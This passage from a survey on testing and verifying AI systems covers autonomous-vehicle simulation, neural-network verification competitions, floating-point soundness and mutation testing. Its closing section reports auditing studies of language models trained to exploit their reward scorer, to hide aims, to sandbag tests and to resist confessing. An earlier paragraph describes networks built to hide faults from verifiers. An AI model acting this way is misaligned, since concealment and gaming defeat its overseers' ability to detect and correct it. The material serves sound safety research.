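In accelerated traffic, the car's estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also showed that the car could get stuck in a small roundabout if another vehicle entered at a particular position. The software's developers fixed this fault after the team reported it. A system this unsafe hardly needs accelerated testing, because ordinary simulation would estimate its crash rate to within 30% in about 10,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 10 million miles.

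Both studies require data on how often other drivers take each action in real traffic. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids this requirement by measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios, such as those in which the vehicles would collide within one second if they kept their speeds. This could help in a military setting, where nobody has a representative record of an opponent's tactics. But the volume gives equal weight to common and rare scenarios, so a car with a smaller dangerous volume can crash more often if its dangerous scenarios are the common ones.

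### Fixed images and closed-loop driving

If running the simulated car takes too long, a tester may check the steering network on fixed images instead. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, extended their earlier comparison of the two methods to three networks and 90 simulated scenarios. They defined failure as an average steering error of 2.5 degrees or more on fixed images, or as straying about a metre or more from the centre of the lane when the network steered the simulated car. The two limits roughly correspond, since a car at 30 km/h with a constant error of 2.5 degrees strays about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

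| Network | Failed both tests | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only on fixed images | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 |

Tests on fixed images missed 150 of the 224 failures found in closed-loop tests. They raised 76 alarms, of which only two were false, both because the road was too short for the car to stray further. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for road or weather conditions in which the two kinds of test would agree, so that engineers could skip the slower closed-loop test. None of the rules they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

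The closed-loop failures occurred in simulation, so some may have been false alarms. To check the simulated images, the team compared prediction errors on real road video with errors on similar simulated scenes. The average errors differed by at most 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. In the remaining Chauffeur pairs, the error was always larger on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's failures in the simulated car may therefore have come from the artificial images.

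Individual errors by an object detector may also be harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a car can brake harder after one missed detection, but may collide if the detector keeps missing the obstacle. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and a collision follows ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in any given ten consecutive frames is 1 in 10 billion. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 4%, even though the detector's accuracy on individual images is the same. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore work backwards from a dangerous movement of the vehicle to the patterns of errors that could cause it, and set limits on how often those patterns may occur.

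### From simulated to physical vehicles

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulated car with a physical one at 1:16 scale. The same three steering networks drove both cars around matching tracks without other traffic. The networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the cars did not always follow the same path.

The team then tested the networks with corrupted images and with adversarial attacks, which add calculated changes intended to cause errors. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in simulation, so the simulated tests underestimated the danger. Under adversarial attacks, the physical car was more robust than the simulated one, and the simulated failures did not correlate with real ones, so many of them were false alarms. Making the simulated task uniformly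 harder or easier cannot correct both errors.

The comparison also depended on an imperfect oracle. The physical car had no instrument to measure its distance from the centre of the track, so a network estimated the distance from camera images. The team trained this network on simulated images that another network had altered to look real. Some apparent differences between the two cars may therefore reflect errors in the estimated positions. Tests of a small car on an empty track also provide limited evidence about full-size vehicles in traffic.

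In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran scenarios in a simulator and repeated a selection of them on a test track with a full-size car. Some, but not all, of the simulated failures recurred on the track. The team concluded that simulation is an effective way to choose track tests, which is a weaker claim than saying that a simulated failure rate holds for the real car.

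Liu and colleagues also used a track in 2026, but with limited aims. A Tesla passed all ten predefined tests, each involving a dummy vehicle or a dummy child. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A real car running Autoware crashed in virtual traffic, as Autoware had in the simulator. In both settings, the team gave the software the exact positions of the virtual cars instead of making it detect them, so the matching results provide no evidence about perception.

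### Verdicts that change between runs

A simulator may also produce different movements when the same software repeats the same scenario. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the game engines behind many driving simulators are seldom deterministic, partly because parallel processes may finish in a different order from one run to the next. Even a small difference in movement can determine whether two cars touch.

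One clean run provides little evidence about a scenario whose outcome varies between runs. Liu and colleagues ran each predefined case three times and counted any collision as a failure. A case that ends in a collision 10% of the time would pass this test 73% of the time. Detecting such a case with 95% confidence takes 29 runs.

Unstable results also distort automated searches for failures. If a program tries 1,000 variants of a scenario and keeps the one in which the cars came closest, it will tend to select a run in which chance made the gap unusually small. When the tester repeats that scenario, the gap will probably be larger, and the failure may disappear. She should therefore rerun every counterexample and report the share of runs that fail. If part of the variation comes from the computer's workload rather than from traffic or weather, that share still doesn't measure the failure rate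 on the road.

### Second simulators and field data

A tester can run the same scenarios in a second simulator, but must then decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose each simulator raises a false alarm on 20% of safe scenarios and misses 20% of real failures, and their mistakes are independent. If the tester accepts only alarms that both simulators raise, false alarms fall to 4% but missed failures rise to 36%. If she accepts an alarm from either, missed failures fall to 4% but false alarms rise to 36%. If the simulators disagree on few enough scenarios, she can run those on a test track to settle them.

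The two simulators' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Two companies may simplify wet roads or reflections in the same way, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If both simulators make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing.

Field data can expose mistakes that simulators share. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* that an inaccurate simulator can lead testers to accept a false safety claim, so testers must check the simulator's behaviour against physical tests.

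Liu and colleagues simulated human drivers and compared the crashes between them with Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the data, and its mix of crash types was close to that recorded in Ann Arbor.

This agreement supports the simulator's overall crash rate for human drivers, but it doesn't show that simulated drivers would respond realistically to an automated car that stops in the middle of a roundabout. The team also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing simulations represent drivers' behaviour, vehicles' movements and the frequency of different scenes. Its proposed system, CrashSim, retrieves real crash information that suits the current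 scene and uses it to guide the simulated vehicles.

A tester can also use a few physical trials to correct a simulated failure rate. Suppose a system fails 100 of 1,000 representative scenarios in a simulator. The tester repeats a random 20 of the failures and a random 20 of the passes on a track. Twelve of the failures recur, and one of the passes fails. She estimates the real failure rate at 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10.5%. This is close to the simulated rate of 10%, even though the simulator was wrong about many individual scenarios.

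Over 40% of her estimate comes from the single failure among the simulated passes. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in 20 trials runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so from this uncertainty alone, the real failure rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 28%. To narrow that range, she would have to take many more simulated passes to the track, where most would probably pass again. If she had taken only simulated failures to the track, she could have measured the false alarms but would have learned nothing about the failures the simulator missed.

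## Formal verification of neural networks

Track tests, simulations and search programs check one input or run at a time, which leaves the cases in between unchecked. A formal verifier checks a whole set of inputs at once. Given a network, a set C of inputs and a function h computed from the network's output, it tries to prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in C. For an image classifier, C might contain every image whose pixel values all lie within 2/255 of those in one photograph of a truck, and h(x) could be the network's score for "truck" minus its highest score for any other class. If h is positive throughout C, the network classifies every image in C as a truck.

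### A proof by hand

A very small network illustrates the method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it has two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network outputs their sum, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that this sum is always below 1.5, which means proving that h(x), defined as 1.5 minus the sum, is always positive. Testing a thousand random inputs would produce only sums of 1 or less, but it would not prove that the bound holds for the untested inputs.

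Bound propagation calculates limits on the outputs of the first layer, uses them to calculate limits for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network. The simplest version uses intervals. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although x and −x can never both be positive.

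Branch and bound gives a tighter bound by splitting the input set. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the sum never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Better bounds sometimes make the split unnecessary. Over the whole range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two lines, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate from layer to layer, so verifiers still need to split.

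When a neuron's input can be positive or negative, verifiers often treat the two cases separately, because the neuron is linear in each. Thirty such neurons allow up to 2³⁰ combinations of signs, or about a billion, although good bounds can eliminate many of them at once. The general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*), so no known method solves it in polynomial time in the worst case.

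Interval bounds are sound, meaning they never prove a false claim about the network, but they are incomplete, because on the undivided set above they give neither a proof nor a counterexample. Branch and bound can make a verifier for ReLU networks complete, since enough splits leave only pieces on which the network is linear. That many splits may take years, so users set a time limit. A timeout leaves the question open even if the verifier had proved 99% of the pieces, because a counterexample may lie in the remaining 1%.

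### The annual competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on standard problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. In the regular track, it settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

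The next edition of the competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), finding counterexamples for 1,182 and proofs for 1,982. The table shows how its results varied between benchmarks.

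| Benchmark in 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

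The 94% does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network, because researchers choose the problems and, for several benchmarks, simplified the networks so that verifiers could handle them. No tool proved any property on the traffic-sign benchmark.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD search and then calculates bounds without splitting, so its results give some idea of what splitting adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. α,β-CROWN found 17% more counterexamples and 3.6 times as many proofs, though part of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

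### Wrong proofs

Verifiers can contain bugs. When two tools disagree, the competition requires the one claiming a violation to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

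With exact scoring, the organisers counted 55 wrong results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. With the tolerance, they counted 437 for SobolBox, 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA, as well as 19 for NNV and 2 for PyRAT, which had not been on the list before. Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained wrong results, so all the additional errors were claimed proofs that the tolerance overturned. Most came from SobolBox, which declares a property true if sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound.

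The organisers changed the rule in 2026 because a tolerance can make a true property false. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within C. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Eight of the 13 tools had wrong results, from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

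These counts are minimums, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, one of the benchmarks, includes hidden counterexamples to catch such proofs. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on a benchmark of vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

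### The case for proof

A proof rules out even failures too rare for testing to find. If even one input in a trillion within C violates the property, a sound verifier cannot prove that the property holds. The proof also requires no estimate of how often each input occurs. Once the property is proved, even an attacker who knows everything about the network cannot find an input in C that violates it.

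A verifier can put a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, whereas attacks can only put an upper bound on it. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of the images would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 2/255, and it ran out of time on another 6.6%. The network's true robust accuracy for changes of that size is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%, regardless of what attacks are invented later.

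The verifier timed out on 2,994 images across the six networks, and these images alone used about 35 days of computing. Training for provability also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. At the larger limit of 8/255, the network trained for provability classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, while the network that Madry and colleagues trained against attacks classified 87.1% correctly. The verifier proved 35.5% of images robust for the first network.

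Proof is most useful when a network has so few inputs that the proof can cover every situation the network is meant to handle. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems on ACAS Xu, a family of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Engineers can state the requirements of such networks as ranges of numbers. For example, they can require the network to output a turn whenever another aircraft is within a given range of distances and angles.

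### Small regions and large networks

For images, C is usually a tiny region around one picture. The MetaRoom benchmark covers indoor photographs taken while a robot's camera moves slightly, for example by up to a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties. Covering one metre of camera movement along a single axis with ranges of that size would take 50,000 proofs for each scene.

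Even these regions do not match the camera's movement exactly. The benchmark records each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, then lets every pixel vary independently within that range. Because many of the resulting images could never come from the camera, a proof for all of them is stronger than necessary, and a counterexample may be a false alarm. The verifier found six counterexamples in MetaRoom, and someone would have to check whether any real camera position reproduces them.

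Network size matters too, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of their 200 problems. Transformers use more kinds of non-linear calculation than VGG-16, so their bounds loosen faster. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the transformers to two or three layers, with an accuracy of about 60%.

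Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can have inputs of either sign, without changing the network's outputs. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems, while PyRAT settled 94. Designing a network with verification in mind can therefore make a proof easier to obtain.

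### Specifying what a detector must see

To verify that a detector misses no pedestrian, the input set C would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. An exact test for membership in that set would itself be a perfect detector.

The competition's detector benchmark uses a narrower property. Its network, a reduced version of YOLO, takes a 52-by-52-pixel image and proposes 845 boxes. The verifier must show that, for any small change to a given image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Each of the 66 proofs from α,β-CROWN therefore covers only small changes to one image. The proofs do not rule out false detections, because the property allows any number of extra boxes. They also do not reveal a pedestrian that the detector misses in the original image, because the property only concerns whether a correct detection persists.

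Some researchers define C with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, this generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. C is then a range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to specify. In 2026 the best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, so they exclude a vehicle covered by a tarpaulin if the generator never learned to draw one.

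Language raises the same problem. The safeNLP benchmark takes sentences such as medical questions, rewrites each in several ways, and uses a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. C is the smallest box that contains all the versions of one sentence. The verifier checks a small classifier on that box, not the language model. α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and refuted 662. Some refutations may be false alarms because the points they rely on may not correspond to any possible sentence, and a proof may give false assurance because a new rewording may fall outside the box.

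### The analysed model and the deployed program

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision. Suppose a network computes (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ − 0.5 and the input set C contains only x = 1. In exact arithmetic the output is 0.5, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is positive. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the computer cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so the deployed program returns −0.5.

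The order of operations also matters. If the computer subtracts 2²⁴ from itself before adding 1, it gets the right answer. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same program can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed program can produce. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not establish practical soundness, because the result would still describe the real-number function and not the deployed program.

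Researchers have built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its precision or order of addition, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A dishonest supplier could therefore give a military buyer a network with a valid proof and a hidden fault. The risk is smaller with a network from a trusted team, and arises mainly where h is close to zero. Requiring h to exceed a safety margin protects against small rounding errors, but not against a network designed to amplify them.

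*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. One remedy is to verify the program that will run, usually written in C. A file in ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, is not enough for this because it does not specify details such as the order of additions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues note can keep rounding errors within known bounds. In either case, the proof applies to one implementation, and engineers must repeat it if they change the processor or the software in a way that alters the calculation.

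### Proofs about a closed loop

Small errors can accumulate, so a proof about one output of a steering network does not show that the car stays in its lane. Closed-loop reachability extends the analysis over time. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and calculates a set that contains every command the network could give. It then uses a model of the car to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step and checks that no set of states includes a collision.

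The computed sets of possible states must not grow too fast. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and the controller halves the error at each step. A verifier that uses plain intervals records only that the position is between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bound is almost 58 metres, while the true distance is at most a millimetre. CORA and other tools avoid much of this growth by using shapes that record how the correction depends on the position. Even so, the sets usually become looser over time, and the proof covers only a fixed number of steps.

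A safety certificate can remove the time limit on a safety proof. The certificate is a function, often another neural network, that marks some states as safe. The verifier tries to prove that no marked state breaks a safety rule and that one step from any marked state leads to a marked state. If the proof succeeds, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. In the competition's cersyve benchmark, which covers control tasks described by two to six numbers, three tools settled all 12 problems in 2026 and found that half of the certificates were false.

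Both approaches depend on a model of the surroundings, so, like simulators, they are limited by that model's accuracy. In a benchmark on the stability of a small drone, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a neural network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle such networks more easily. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of the benchmark's properties. Their 68 proofs apply to the imitation. Whether they also apply to the drone depends on how closely the network matches the equations, and on wind and wear, which the equations may omit.

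### Probabilistic guarantees

Probabilistic methods can handle larger networks because they don't guarantee a result for every input. NNV and its successor n2v can do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of earlier results to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a tester draws 999 random inputs from C and records how much each one changes the network's output. If she draws one more in the same way, all 1,000 are equally likely to produce the largest change. The chance that the new input produces a larger change than any of the first 999 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, however large or complicated the network is.

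This is much closer to testing on a representative sample than to a proof. The guarantee depends on how the tester draws the inputs, and fails if an opponent chooses the next one. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over many repetitions of the procedure. For 95% confidence that her particular limit holds for all but 1 in 1,000 inputs, she again needs 2,995 draws. Even a valid guarantee allows a few inputs in C to cause a severe failure, which a sound proof would exclude.

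### An industrial trial

In April 2023, the aircraft-systems company Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint study outlined in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The study matched formal methods to the evidence that EASA expects from developers of learned systems, then applied the methods to a network that estimates a mechanical component's remaining useful life from sensor readings. Engineers checked data quality with statistical methods, verified properties of the network, and assessed how well the verification scaled.

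Collins also gave the problem to VNN-COMP, with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. The robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to move in the right direction as readings rise or fall, or to stay within an expected range when the readings stay within theirs. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

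Verifying a realistic aviation network of this size is therefore practical. The 17 counterexamples are harder to interpret, because a network may be right to change its estimate when several readings change by 40%. Many of the properties also cover only inputs near randomly chosen test points. The study was partly commercial, since its stated goals included positioning Collins as a technology leader.

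Collins engineers also used the Marabou verifier to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft (within 2,750 metres) flying in the same direction, but they found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer expected networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs to be able to meet even the strictest aviation requirements. He considered perception networks the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to write.

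## Comparing methods on systems with planted failures

When a verifier runs out of time or a series of tests ends without a failure, nobody knows whether there was a failure to find. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting failures in a system and counting how many a method finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted failures, its detection power for failures of that kind is about 75%. If it also finds 30 failures that nobody planted, and these are equally hard to find, the system probably has about 40 of them, including ten not yet found. But if the unplanted failures are half as likely to be found, the system probably has about 80, including 50 not yet found. How useful planted failures are therefore depends on how closely they resemble natural ones.

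### Mutation testing

In ordinary software, mutation testing plants faults by making small changes to a program. Each changed copy is a mutant, and a test kills the mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the copy. The share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are. This measure works if tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite evidence for this assumption from Java projects and production code at Google.

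*DeepMutation* (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in two ways. Source-level mutation changes the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some images or removing a layer, and then trains a new network. Model-level mutation changes a trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights. *DeepMutation* left open how closely these faults resemble the ones people introduce.

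DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova and colleagues published in 2021, makes 24 types of change to machine-learning systems. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), these come from 793 faults in actual systems. The changes include wrong labels, missing data, a badly chosen learning rate and an unsuitable loss function. DeepCrime makes every change before training, so each altered version, or mutant, requires a new training run. Ahmed and colleagues cite a measurement in which changing a trained network instead took about 1/150 of the time.

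To find out which kind of mutant is more realistic, Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 real faults and their repairs. They made mutants of each repaired version with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, which changes trained networks. Because training involves chance, they trained each model five times. For each test input, they recorded how often the repaired network was right and the mutant or faulty network was wrong.

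The study compared mutants with real faults using two measures, coupling strength and overlap. Suppose a mutant fails on 20 test images, the real fault causes failures on 80, and 15 images are in both groups. The coupling strength is 15/20, or 75%, which is the share of images exposing the mutant that also expose the real fault. The overlap is 15/85, or 18%, because the two groups contain 85 different images.

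DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, counting ties in DeepCrime's favour. Its best types of change reached a median coupling of about 60% but a median overlap of only 15% to 25%, so even the more realistic mutants mostly failed on different inputs from the real fault. Mutants were least like faults in training data, with overlap below 40%. This is a serious limitation for learned systems, where gaps in the data cause failures such as SMIRK's confusion of cylinders with people at close range.

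High coupling can also be misleading. If a real fault makes a network wrong on every input, its coupling with any mutant is 100%, because every image that kills the mutant also exposes the fault. Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from its mutants being more severe. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that fall below a quality threshold, so the ones it keeps are mild and will overlap little with a fault that ruins the network.

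Ahmed and colleagues selected the real faults from an initial 221, excluding, among others, those that crashed the program or that they could not run in a common environment. Many real faults also combine several mistakes, such as a wrong loss function and a wrong activation function, while DeepCrime plants one at a time. Mutants are still useful for finding weak tests, since a test set that fails to detect that a tenth of the training data is mislabelled has a clear gap. But a high mutation score is weaker evidence that the tests would catch natural faults.

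### Counterexamples hidden from attack

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fail at points chosen in advance, in order to catch false proofs by verifiers. They built 26 small networks that classify lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers into two classes. For each network, they chose ten inputs, defined a region around each where the network's answer should not change, and placed one counterexample at random near the region's edge.

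Training had two conflicting aims. The network had to give the wrong answer at each planted counterexample and the right answer at every point a PGD attack reached. The team let the wrong answers win by only a small margin, because attacks tend to find wrong answers in which the network is very confident. They also trained on the points from the last 300 rounds of attack, because training against new attacks often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones.

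After training, the team tried to find counterexamples with AutoAttack and with a much stronger version of PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each). They kept only the 206 of the original 260 cases in which all the attacks failed. In two networks they examined, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a point the network classified correctly, although the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction.

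The attacks score zero on these 206 cases because the team removed every case the attacks solved, so the zero does not measure the attacks' power. They succeeded on 54 of the original 260 cases (21%), and even this figure comes from networks trained to resist PGD.

Each verifier then had 100 seconds per case. Every property was false, so a correct verifier could return a counterexample or no answer, but never a proof. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of cases.

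| Verifier | False proofs among the 206 cases |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

No tool settled more than about a fifth of the cases, even counting false proofs as settled. Zhou and colleagues give only averages for the counterexamples found, but these imply that α,β-CROWN, when splitting on neurons, found ten and left 186 cases undecided. PyRAT and the newer version of Marabou could not analyse the 20 cases that used vision transformers. The older version of Marabou gave 19 of its false proofs on those cases.

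The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both tools use to calculate bounds. In layers that average blocks of neighbouring numbers, the library treated the distance from one block to the next as always equal to the block's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. An engineer who trusted one of these proofs because both tools agreed would have gained nothing from running the second tool. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with an outside optimisation program. The same version of Marabou had reported proofs for every property in a 2023 competition benchmark on vision transformers, where no participant had found a counterexample.

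A tool that never returned an answer would also have no false proofs, so a fair score must count useful answers. The benchmark contains another 260 cases without planted counterexamples, partly to stop developers from assuming that every property is false. On the networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN proved 45% of these cases when splitting on neurons, and PyRAT proved 25%. PyRAT therefore avoided false proofs while still returning useful answers, but this result covers only the types of layer in the benchmark.

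### Audits of models with a hidden aim

An audit of a language model looks for aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Researchers test auditing methods on "model organisms", models they trained to have such an aim or habit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it.

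The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The study also used methods that don't require access to the model's internals, such as making the model write the user's next message, which may reveal information it conceals when answering as an assistant. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 19% to 99% at 95% confidence. The same teams can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. In another auditing game from 2025, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and their answers alone were not enough to identify them.

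Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They gave each copy of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. In each audit, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

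| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

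The three most successful tools need no access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote varied prompts for them, and without its help the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent often used them badly or not at all. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Sometimes, though, internal tools helped a great deal. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16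 audits, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words) in 14.

An average success rate also does not show which behaviours a tool finds. With Petri's summaries, the agent discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 in ordinary conversation. But it discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, compared with 60 in ordinary conversation. The scoring also ignores false alarms, since an audit succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right. Nine wrong guesses could mean a lot of work for a developer who has to investigate each one.

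In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly when access to a model's internals helps. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An auditing program saw ten decisions and tried to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how much each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

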